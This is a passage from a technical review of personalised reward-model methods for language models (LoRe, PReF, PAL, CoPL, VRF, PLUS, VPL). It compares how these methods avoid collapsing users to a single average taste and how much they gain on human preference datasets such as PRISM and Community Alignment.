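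Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial users with strongly opposed tastes. With one shared function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing, while their method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. Its second function can be the reverse of the first, so weights of (0.9, 0.1) give a user 0.8 · φ_1 and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give −0.8 · φ_1.

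In general, non-negative weights need only one more function than signed weights to represent the same range of users, so the restriction makes little difference as long as the functions stay different. If they all converge on one function, every LoRe user gets the same score again, whereas signed weights could still represent two opposed groups.

Convergence can also sustain itself. If the functions are identical, changing a user's weights changes nothing, so the weights receive no useful gradient. If every user weights all the functions equally, each function receives the same gradient, so identical functions stay identical. This is the same deadlock as the one between VPL's encoder and decoder, although random starting values normally keep LoRe from starting in exactly this state.

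### Giving the weights a head start

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present PReF, a method that allows negative weights. They warn that training the weights and functions together can end in "trivial or uninformative user vectors", so they choose the starting point carefully.

Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few underlying patterns, supplies starting values for the weights and for the functions' scores. The model therefore contains differences between users before the first training step. When they trained ten models without this start, the results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. This fits the view that collapse depends on the path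 of training.

PReF also penalises the squared size of the user's weights. This penalty resembles the μ² part of VPL's KL term but is easier to reduce, because halving all the weights and doubling all the functions cuts it to a quarter and leaves every score unchanged. In VPL, shrinking the means makes them harder to distinguish from the noise that the model adds to z, and the KL term also penalises reducing that noise.

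For a new user, PReF fits the weights with the same kind of penalty. Before the user has compared any responses, the best weights are all zero, so every response gets the same score and PReF predicts 50% for every pair rather than the average user's choice. It then asks the user about the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain given their answers so far. About 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

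Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL (described below) on 84 simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking long answers or formal ones. A language model playing the user judged the personalised responses against ordinary ones.

| Method | Win rate after 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
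| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL had clearly not collapsed here. It did as well as PReF with five answers but gained nothing from more than ten.

They also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons and showed them 15 pairs containing a default GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging, but some of the changes may have appealed to most people, whatever their weights. Also showing volunteers responses personalised for someone else would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general improvements.

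For its starting point, PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, which is rare. In PRISM, for example, users wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add about 50 simulated judgements per prompt.

### Users as mixtures of typical users

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, give each user an ideal point, and an answer scores higher the closer it lies to that point. The ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes, which are points that all users share:

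a_u = w_u1 · p_1 + … + w_uK · p_K,

r_u(A) = −‖f(A) − f(a_u)‖².

The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1, and f is a small neural network that places answers and ideal points in the same space.

Suppose −1 on a scale stands for a very short answer and +1 for a very long one. Users with ideal points at −1 and +1 have opposite tastes, and a user at 0 likes medium-length answers best. A weighted sum whose only function is length can't represent that third user, because it always favours one end of the scale.

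To add a user, the developer fits that user's K weights and keeps the prototypes fixed. Before the user has made any comparisons, PAL can use the average weights of all known users, so a new user starts as the average user and moves away from it. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear version, that the number of comparisons needed per user grows with K and not with the size of the embedding. The proof assumes that the number of users is at least on the order of the embedding's size squared, or about a million users for embeddings of 1,000 numbers. Because the result is an upper limit on the error, PAL may need far fewer users in practice.

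PAL can collapse if the prototypes merge or if training gives all users the same mixture. It also can't accurately represent users whose tastes lie outside the range of the prototypes. If the prototypes sit at 0 and 1, a user whose ideal point is 2 gets a point no higher than 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It could especially hurt users with rare tastes, because a small group has little influence on where training puts the prototypes.

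In one test, most users preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8% of choices for known users and 91.6% for new users who had supplied ten comparisons. An earlier personalised method predicted 91.0% and 55.3%. That method treats all new users alike, so the 36-point gap for new users mainly shows that adapting to them helps, and is only weak evidence that prototypes are a good way to do it.

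The number of prototypes a dataset needs is also a rough measure of how much its users differ. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL needed only one prototype, meaning one ideal point for everybody, to beat earlier models. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions to the people choosing had removed much of their disagreement. When they added red and blue filters to the images and gave users opposite colour preferences, PAL predicted up to 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike.

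### Learning from users who made the same choices

CoPL, by Choi and colleagues, builds a graph with one node for each user and one for each answer. Positive links join users to the answers they chose, and negative links join them to the answers they rejected. Every node has a vector. In each round, the model updates each user's vector from those of the linked answers, treating positive and negative links differently, and each answer's vector from those of the linked users. After two rounds, users who judged the same answers have influenced one another's vectors, and more rounds extend this influence to users who have no answers in common.

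This helps when each user has made only a few comparisons. In one of their experiments, 10,000 simulated users each judged 8 pairs from a pool of 25,993. If users draw their pairs at random, two users have about a 0.25% chance of sharing a pair, so each user shares a pair with only about 25 others. The longer chains of links let the model use the rest of the data.

Choi and colleagues first train the user vectors to predict choices from the graph alone, so the vectors can become useful before the language model is trained. They then train a language model to score the text of answers. This model has several small sets of additional weights, called experts, and uses each user's vector to select one. The model can still collapse if it selects the same expert for everyone. A developer can check for this by counting the users assigned to each expert.

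Graph models have another way of losing users, known as over-smoothing. Too many rounds of averaging between neighbours can make all the vectors alike.

For a new user, CoPL finds existing users connected through positive links and measures how well each one's predicted preferences fit the new user's comparisons. It then averages their vectors, giving more weight to those who fit better. If the new user's choices have total log-probabilities of −1 and −3 under two neighbours' predicted preferences, the first neighbour gets 88% of the weight and the second 12% (at a temperature of 1). As in PAL, the new user's vector is always a blend of existing ones, and it becomes an unweighted average of the neighbours' vectors if all the neighbours fit equally well.

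Choi and colleagues report that CoPL beat VPL, PAL and other personalised models for both known and new users, and that the graph and the experts each contributed to the improvement. All the users were simulated and shared a pool of questions. On data like PRISM, where people rated answers to their own prompts, the graph would have almost no links between users, so CoPL would have little information to pass between them.

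### Distributions for users and functions

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation (VRF) combines VPL's encoder with reward factorisation. As in VPL, the encoder describes the user with a bell-shaped distribution. It produces one distribution per comparison and then combines them, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the combined distribution has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8.

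Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space. A user's weight on a function depends on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far apart they are:

W² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖s_u − s_k‖²) / D,

w_uk = exp(−W²_uk / τ) / Σ_j exp(−W²_uj / τ).

D is the number of dimensions, 64 in the paper's experiments, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest function. With one dimension, τ = 1, and two functions at +1 and −1 with equal spreads, a user at 0.5 with the same spread gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a user at −0.5 gets the reverse. If the encoder put everyone at 0, every user would get weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

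Lee and colleagues present the distance as a way to account for the user's uncertainty, but the user's spread affects the weights only where the functions' spreads differ. If all the functions have the same spread, the user's spread adds the same amount to every distance and cancels out of the weights.

VRF also accounts for uncertainty in its training loss. When a user's weights are split between functions that score a pair differently, VRF moves the predicted probability towards 50%. With weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and reward differences of +3 and −3, the ordinary formula gives a probability of 91%, and VRF gives 81%.

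Two other parts of VRF are directly relevant to collapse. One is a **separation loss**, which pushes the functions' distributions apart until each pair is at least a set distance from each other. Without it, the functions could occupy the same place, which would make users' weights meaningless. However, the loss doesn't act on the scores, so two functions could be far apart and still score every answer alike. Users with different weights would then get the same rewards.

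The other is a **mixture prior**. VPL's KL term is zero when every user sits at the centre of a single bell curve. VRF's prior is an equal mixture of the functions' distributions. If these are well separated, no single user's distribution can match the whole mixture, and the KL term is lowest when it matches one of them. The term is then about ln K, or 2.08 for eight functions, whether users spread evenly over the functions or all gather on one. The mixture therefore removes the pull towards a common centre, but only the prediction loss pushes users apart.

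The table shows Lee and colleagues' results from changing one part at a time. PersonalLLM has simulated users, while the other two datasets contain choices by real people, who compared summaries in TL;DR and chatbot answers in PRISM.

| Model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Without the separation loss | 91.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Single bell curve as the prior | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
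| Without the KL term | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary training loss | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| Single reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |

On PersonalLLM and PRISM, a KL term with a single centre performed worse than no KL term, which is some evidence that the pull towards the centre does harm. The mixture prior performed better than both on all three datasets.

### VRF against the other methods

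Lee and colleagues also retrained VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF with the same small language model. These are the results for the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, where known users supplied 45 comparisons and new users supplied 9.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
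| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

For new users, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all did worse than a single reward. Collapse alone would not cause this, since a well-trained collapsed model should match the single reward. PReF's figures suggest overfitting instead. With 45 comparisons, its weights improved predictions by four points, but with only nine comparisons, it did nine points worse than a model with no information about the user. For users with so little data, the average user's scores would have worked better.

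The dataset suits VRF. Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a non-negative mixture of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form of reward that VRF and LoRe assume. LoRe did not benefit from this in Lee and colleagues' test, although its own paper reports 93.8% on the same kind of data, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. The LoRe team kept the language model frozen, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all of it, and this raised the single reward to 90.4%. (LoRe's published accuracies are also unreliable because of the formatting fault in its code.)

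The methods differed only slightly in how well they predicted real people's choices. On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, PAL 60.8%, a single reward 60.1%, LoRe 60.0% and VPL 59.2%. On the larger TL;DR set, VRF reached 62.9%, LoRe 61.7%, PAL 61.2%, the single reward 60.9% and VPL 57.7%.

Even VRF's gain of 1.7 points on PRISM may not come entirely from modeling the user. With the ordinary training loss, VRF fell to 58.2%, below the single reward. The special loss, which also made VRF's probabilities more accurate, may account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that PRISM users were spread over all the shared functions, so the weights had not collapsed onto a single function. The own-versus-other-user test can check whether this spread reflects taste or topic.

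VRF is also fast, because its encoder computes a new user's weights in a single pass. This took 0.6 milliseconds per user, excluding the time the language model takes to process the comparisons. PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit the weights instead, took between 83 and 114 milliseconds.

### Describing the user in words

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with text. In its method, PLUS, a language model reads a user's past comparisons and writes a short summary, which a reward model reads together with the prompt and the answer. To add a new user, the developer only has to run the summariser. PLUS can also work from ordinary conversations without rejected answers. Using these conversations lowered its accuracy on the two-type data only from 69.4% to 68.3%.

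No gradient can pass through the words of the summary, so Nam and colleagues train the summariser by reinforcement learning. It receives the reward

ln σ( r(chosen | summary) − r(rejected | summary) ).

A summary's reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, so the reward is higher when the summary better helps the reward model predict the user's choice. Training alternates between the two models, so each adapts to the other.

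The table gives results on versions of UltraFeedback-P that Nam and colleagues filtered to remove pairs on which all user types agree. The reward model had 0.5 billion parameters and the summariser 3 billion.

| What the reward model received | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL's user vector | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| The user's whole history as text | 59.6% | 57.2% |
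| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preferences, stated in words | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The learned summaries were as useful as a correct description of the user on the two-type data, but achieved about half of the possible gain on the four-type data. VPL again did barely better than a single reward.

On the two-type data, PLUS needed to train both the summariser and the reward model. When Nam and colleagues trained only the summariser, accuracy stayed between 42% and 53%. When they trained only a 3-billion-parameter reward model, it stayed near 59%, even with summaries written by GPT-4o. PLUS therefore depends on two networks learning together, as VPL does, but both of its networks can already read and write, so even the first summaries contain some usable information. On Pets, summaries from the untrained summariser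 were enough for 96.2% accuracy.

Because PLUS describes users in words, it can also generalize to new subjects. Nam and colleagues trained models on users who preferred cats or dogs and tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.7% of the test users' choices correctly, while VPL predicted 44.8%, no better than guessing.

### Can summaries become generic?

When a user representation is written as text, collapse means a summary that would fit almost anyone, and the untrained summariser often wrote summaries like this. For one user in Pets, it wrote that the user liked "affectionate and playful qualities in pets", which does not distinguish a cat lover from a dog lover. For another, it wrote only that the user preferred short, factual information. After training, a typical summary stated that the user wanted information about cats.

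On PRISM, even the trained summaries look fairly generic. The published examples describe users who want detailed explanations, several perspectives, credible sources or a balance between detail and brevity. These may be accurate, but they would suit a large share of chatbot users. The accuracy figures for known users are consistent with this. PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations, compared with 61.8% for distributional preference learning, which has no information about the user, and 59.8% for a single reward model. Nam and colleagues report that all the personalised reward models, including PLUS, performed poorly for users outside the training data.

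The summaries seemed more useful when Nam and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o. For new PRISM users, responses written with the summary beat default responses 72% of the time, as scored by a reward model trained on users' stated priorities. But a summary asking for detailed and balanced answers might improve the score for almost every user. When GPT-4o predicted which of two existing answers a new user had chosen, the summaries raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% both with and without them.

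Swapping summaries between users would show how much of the benefit comes from personalization. This is easier with text than with vectors, and a developer can read a sample of the summaries to see whether they differ. The main practical drawback is the reinforcement learning, which Nam and colleagues say may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### What each design guards against

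The designs protect against different causes of collapse, as the table shows.

| Design | What it guards against | How users can still get the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | The pull of a prior | The shared functions converge |
| PReF | The pull of a prior, and a start without user differences | Users' weights become nearly proportional to one another |
| PAL | The pull of a prior, and too few comparisons per user | The prototypes merge, or users settle on one mixture |
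| CoPL | Too few comparisons per user, and waiting for the decoder | The graph smooths out differences, or one expert serves everyone |
| VRF | The pull towards a single centre, and overlapping functions | Separated functions score answers alike |
| PLUS | A decoder that starts with no way to interpret the user representation | The summaries become generic |

LoRe, PReF and PAL have a further advantage over VPL. They fit each user's weights only to predict that user's choices, so nothing in training pushes the weights to encode the topics of the questions. An encoder that takes the texts as input, as in VPL and VRF, can produce a representation that mostly encodes topics, and a summariser can likewise write a summary that mostly describes them.

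But giving each user a separate vector does not guarantee that the vectors will differ. Suppose that one shared function measures clarity, which everybody likes, and another measures detail. Two users with weights of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have almost parallel vectors, with a cosine of 0.98, because both weight clarity far more than detail. They still choose differently when two answers are equally clear but one is more detailed. If training shrinks the second weight to zero for both users, their vectors become exactly parallel and the disagreement disappears, but accuracy falls only on those few pairs. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each real user, the directions were also close to the shared one, though these users may have disagreed little.

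## Do learned representations capture the tastes of real people?

Most of the results so far come from simulated users, whose tastes the researchers invented. Two large collections of human comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment, allow tests on real people. On these data, information about the user has raised a trained reward model's accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The study that most carefully separated personal taste from shared taste found no gain.

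### Two collections of human comparisons

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the census populations of the UK and the US. Each user filled in a survey about their background and what they want from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations with a range of language models and scored competing answers. Some conversations were on any subject the user liked, and others were about values or controversial issues, which the dataset's creators sought out because they expected people to disagree about them. The dataset links every score to the user's survey.

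Researchers turn the scores into comparisons but get few from each user. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 test comparisons per user and a maximum of 32.

Because users wrote their own prompts, nobody can directly count the pairs they would disagree on. People who disagree about a subject may still prefer the same answer. In one example from Nam and colleagues, a user asked which gender is more important. One answer said that men and women have equal value, and the other declined to make broad claims. Two people with opposite views on gender could easily choose the same one.

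Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues kept the English-language data and found 941 users with at least 100 comparisons each. Their main experiments used the 200-user sample described earlier.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, is a form of reward factorisation that splits each user's weights in two:

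r_u(A) = (m_1 + δ_u1) · φ_1(A) + … + (m_K + δ_uK) · φ_K(A).

All users share the weights m, and the model adds personal weights δ_u for each user u. Suppose that φ_1 scores detail, φ_2 scores clarity, and the shared weights are 0.2 and 1. A user with personal weights of −0.5 and 0 has total weights of −0.3 and 1, so this user dislikes detail although the average user mildly likes it. If everyone's personal weights are set to zero, the model becomes a single reward for the average user.

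The functions φ are linear in embeddings from Skywork, a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training penalises the shared and personal parts separately, and the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using validation data.

Removing the personal weights from a trained model gives a cleaner comparison than training two different models. The full and shared-only models have the same functions, embeddings and training run, and differ only in the personal weights. Because the shared part was fitted alongside those weights, removing them should make predictions worse if they contain anything useful.

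On Community Alignment, Skywork alone predicted 64% of choices and the full model about 67%. Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by only −0.0007, so the whole three-point gain came from learning what this population likes on average.

Eldagla and colleagues checked several ways they might have missed a personal effect. They removed the penalty, which could have been suppressing the personal weights, and it made no difference. To check whether some users had supplied too few comparisons, they looked at the 141 users with at least 200 and the 37 with at least 250. Neither group showed a gain, though the second is small enough that a one-point gain could have gone unnoticed. They also fitted a version with only one function, in which a user with a negative total weight gets the reverse of the average user's preferences on every pair. The total weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 fits.

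The result was the same for new users. The researchers fitted the shared part on 140 users, froze it, and then fitted personal weights for 60 others.

| Comparisons from the new user | Shared part only | With personal weights | Difference (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
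| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

With five or ten comparisons, the personal weights mostly fitted noise. More data reduced the harm but never produced a gain.

On PRISM, the own-versus-other-user test also found a gap of about zero, while the shared part again beat Skywork, by 63.3% to 59.0%.

The average user that a model collapses to depends on who supplied its training data. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared taste learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it predicted 59.8% of choices. On the same test data, Skywork predicted 63.6%, and the shared taste learned from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The two groups of people may want different things, or the prompts and answers may differ too much for a direction learned from one dataset to work on the other.

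### How much the planted preference rules out

In the positive control described earlier, planting a preference raised accuracy on PRISM from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues got almost the same result whether they planted it along a random direction or along one that represented the answer's confidence or fluency.

That control shows that the fitting procedure works, but the planted preference was very strong. Even its weakest version was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would account for only about 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times larger than the typical difference already present in that direction. This ratio is only a rough guide because real embeddings are less even. Every planted comparison also matched the preference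 of the user's true group, whereas real people make mistakes when they compare answers.

The researchers also planted the preference directly in the embeddings, so this control could not reveal whether Skywork's embeddings leave out something that matters to users, such as a certain kind of humour. Their artificial users have the same limitation. Language models wrote the answers, but the researchers calculated each user's choices from the embeddings, so the embeddings necessarily contained the relevant tastes.

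A stronger control would base the planted preference on the text of the answers. For example, half of the users could always choose the answer with more bullet points, and the language model would have to represent that difference by itself.

### The fault in LoRe's code

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, which gives each user non-negative weights on shared functions, predicted preferences and generalised to new users better than earlier methods. Eldagla and colleagues ran the public code and found the formatting fault mentioned earlier.

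In the model's input, a chosen answer appeared as

Try a shorter walk.

while a rejected one appeared as

['Try a shorter walk.']

The test data contained the brackets too, which is how the model reached an accuracy of about 98%.

The brackets also explain why LoRe's shared functions collapsed into one. Brackets predict every user's choices, so each function can reduce its loss by learning to detect them. Once the reward difference reaches 5, the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 99.3%, and almost no error remains from which the functions could learn anything else. In this case the text did make the user representation unnecessary, as one proposed explanation of VPL's collapse assumes.

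LoRe can keep its functions close to the scoring direction of an existing reward model. Because of a second fault, the code loaded that model without its scoring layer and instead took a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both faults and discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected answer. The resulting accuracy of about 59% was no better than that of the existing reward model.

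Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, write that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies, so those results are not evidence that LoRe recovers real people's tastes. Nothing suggests that other studies share the fault. When Lee and colleagues trained LoRe on PRISM for their own comparison, it reached 60.0% accuracy, far below what the brackets would have made possible.

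The corrected LoRe did not do well on Community Alignment either. With five or more functions, it predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of the test comparisons, three points below Skywork alone. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 72.5% in training and 67% in testing. LoRe's functions no longer collapsed, but they memorised the training data, so preventing collapse was not enough to improve predictions.

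### Studies that report gains

Nam and colleagues did find improvements on human data with PLUS, which summarises the user in words. So did Lee and colleagues with VRF, which represents users and functions as distributions. The table shows their results alongside those of Eldagla and colleagues.

| Study and data | Users | Comparisons used to infer each user's taste | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
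| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 known | about 135 | −0.1 points |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 60 new | 5 to 50 | −1.2 to −0.3 points |
| Nam and colleagues, PRISM | 1,000 known | 3 | +3.1 points |
| Nam and colleagues, PRISM | 308 new | 3 | −3.2 points |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 623 known | 9 | +2.1 points |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 623 new | 10 | +1.4 points |
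| Lee and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 known | 150 | +1.8 points |
| Lee and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 new | 50 | +2.0 points |

The three groups used different baselines. Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal part from a fitted model, so their figure measures only what that part contributes. The other two groups compared their method with a separately trained single reward that also differs in architecture or loss. Neither reports an own-versus-other-user test, so some of their gains could come from a better model rather than from information about the user.

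Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on users who had completed all six conversations, and tested it on conversations held out from training and on new users.

| What the model received | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single reward) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Nothing (distributional preference learning) | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL's user vector | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| The user's history as text | 60.1% | 60.6% |
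| Summary from PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's own survey answers | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS was the best model for known users, but for new users it did worse than a single reward model. Nam and colleagues suggest that the models without user information did well on new users by predicting what the majority would choose, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of tastes it contains.

The table also shows roughly how much accuracy can vary by chance or with the choice of test conversations. The single reward uses no information about users, so personalisation cannot explain why its accuracy was 3.1 points higher for new users than for known ones. This difference is as large as PLUS's advantage for known users. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

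Nam and colleagues found much larger gains when they gave PLUS's summaries to GPT-4o and asked it to predict users' choices. For known users, its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 77.25% in conversations about values and from 52.2% to 73% in controversial ones. The newer GPT-4.1 started at 75.5% and 69.1% and gained only about three points in each case. One possible reason is that the summaries gave GPT-4o information about what PRISM users like in general, which GPT-4.1 already had.

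VRF's results are more consistent. Lee and colleagues averaged over five runs, and the gains were similar for known and new users. For each PRISM comparison, they paired a user's highest- and lowest-scored answers, which probably removes many choices the user found difficult.

But the gains were, unexpectedly, no larger when VRF had more data from each user. On TL;DR, VRF gained as much for new users with 50 comparisons as for known users with 150. For new PRISM users, its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each user. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that VRF can infer a user's taste from very little data. It could also mean that part of the advantage comes from VRF's special loss rather than from the user's data.

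### Eight methods side by side

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Only the TL;DR dataset contains human choices, and the paper uses data from the five people who judged the most summaries. In the largest setting, these users averaged at least 7,000 training comparisons each.

The table gives results for TL;DR and for one of eight simulated users in PersonalLLM. This user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs.

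| Method | TL;DR, five real users | Simulated minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64% | 35% |
| VPL | 64% | 35% |
| User's identity written in the prompt | 61% | 36% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 62% | 71% |
| Learned vector for each user (Personalized RM) | 68% | 57% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 59% | 81% |

Personalisation could make a large difference for the simulated minority user, but on the human data only one method beat a single reward shared by all users. Its four-point lead is uncertain because differences of this size can arise between runs or settings. For example, Dong and colleagues report 61% in one table and 66% in another for the method that writes the user's identity in the prompt.

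VPL scored the same as the single reward model for all eight simulated users, to the nearest percentage point. A complete collapse to the average user would produce this result. But two separately trained models would rarely agree so exactly, so the table may instead contain a copying error. Dong and colleagues do not comment on the match.

They attribute the small gains on TL;DR to a lack of disagreement. At least one of the five users dissented on 49% of pairs, but each user sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Even these figures may overstate the differences in taste. If all five users had exactly the same taste, judged every pair and chose wrongly 15% to 20% of the time, they would side with the majority 81% to 86% of the time, and at least one would dissent on more than half of the pairs. The observed disagreement could therefore be all noise. TL;DR doesn't measure how often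 users would repeat their own choices, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement reflects taste.

Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can make a reward model less safe. They tested models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons that includes safety and reasoning. An existing reward model got 92% of the safety comparisons right. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each simulated user in P-SOUPS, a dataset of users with opposed tastes in style and level of detail, and the copies averaged 82%.

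However, a single reward model trained on the same data fell further, to 70%. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on these data, and using separate models reduced it. On the human choices in TL;DR, the separate models scored 93% on safety and the single reward model scored 87%. These results do not show that personalisation itself causes the harm, but developers should still test personalised models for safety.

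### A benchmark built from users' stated needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of weak disagreement by using pairs of answers written to differ in how well they suit a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these needs and one that deliberately left them unmet. Five people then scored the answers from 1 to 5. For meeting the user's needs, the first kind of answer averaged almost 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

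The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases without information about the user. When Ma and colleagues gave it a list of the user's needs, it reached 98% to 99%. A capable model can therefore apply a user's preferences when given them in words.

Inferring those needs from the user's earlier questions was much harder. Adding the earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn them into a list of likely needs restored the lost accuracy and often raised it slightly further. When VPL with an 8-billion-parameter language model received the user's profile, its accuracy rose from 58% to 63% on questions about art and from 67% to 71% on lifestyle, but did not improve on society. A plain reward model built on a smaller language model did as well or better on all three subjects without a profile. Because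 each user has only one question, Ma and colleagues had to adapt VPL so that its encoder read a written profile instead of past comparisons, which means these results give little evidence about collapse.

The benchmark also does not measure what users would choose, because no user picked between the two answers. The rejected answers were somewhat worse in general. On the questions about society, for example, they averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for the chosen ones. This may partly explain why models without user information did much better than chance. Ma and colleagues offer a related explanation, that many personal needs overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone.

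### Why the gains on human data are small

One explanation is that real users seldom disagree about these pairs, which is consistent with the TL;DR figures and GPT-4.1's performance on PRISM. Without any information about the user, GPT-4.1 predicted 74% of new users' choices, while Nam and colleagues' small reward models reached at most 65%. GPT-4.1 gained more accuracy from judging answers well in general than any of the reward models gained from information about the user.

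People may still have different tastes. *VISTA* found a gap of 8.7 points between using a user's own vector and using another user's to predict answers to a survey about values. People's differences may show up much more clearly when they answer direct questions about religion or politics than when they choose between two polite chatbot answers.

Another explanation is that each user supplies too little data. The formula for expected evidence given earlier allows a rough check. Suppose there are two types of user who disagree on 10% of pairs, and that users choose against their own taste 30% of the time. Fifteen comparisons, as in PRISM, would provide only 0.5 nats of evidence, enough for odds of less than 2 to 1 in favor of the right type. The roughly 135 training comparisons per user in Community Alignment would provide 4.6 nats, enough for odds of almost 100 to 1. Knowing the type would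 raise accuracy by about two points, which Eldagla and colleagues should have noticed.

Lack of data is therefore a plausible explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment. It could still explain the Community Alignment result if the types disagreed on only 2% of pairs, because the evidence would then fall to 0.9 nats and the possible gain to 0.4 points. Real tastes may also vary in many ways at once, which would make them harder to learn than two fixed types.

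The third possibility is that the models cannot represent the differences. A frozen embedding may omit them, and a fixed set of weights cannot describe a user who wants short answers to factual questions but long ones to personal questions.

However, more flexible models have not done much better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model and gained about two points on PRISM. In a separate test with lightweight fine-tuning, replacing a language model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion added only 0.7 points. Nam and colleagues gave a reward model the users' own survey answers, and for new users it did slightly worse than a single reward shared by all users. But those surveys describe taste only crudely. For example, one user shown in the paper gave six of the eight qualities the maximum score.

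For Community Alignment, the first explanation seems the most likely, at least for differences that a linear model could detect. PRISM cannot distinguish between the first two. A better dataset would ask many users about the same pairs and repeat some of the questions weeks later. If their disagreements rarely persisted, any user representation would have little to learn. If the disagreements did persist and the models still showed no gain, researchers could add comparisons per user and fine-tune the embeddings separately to find out which of the two was missing.
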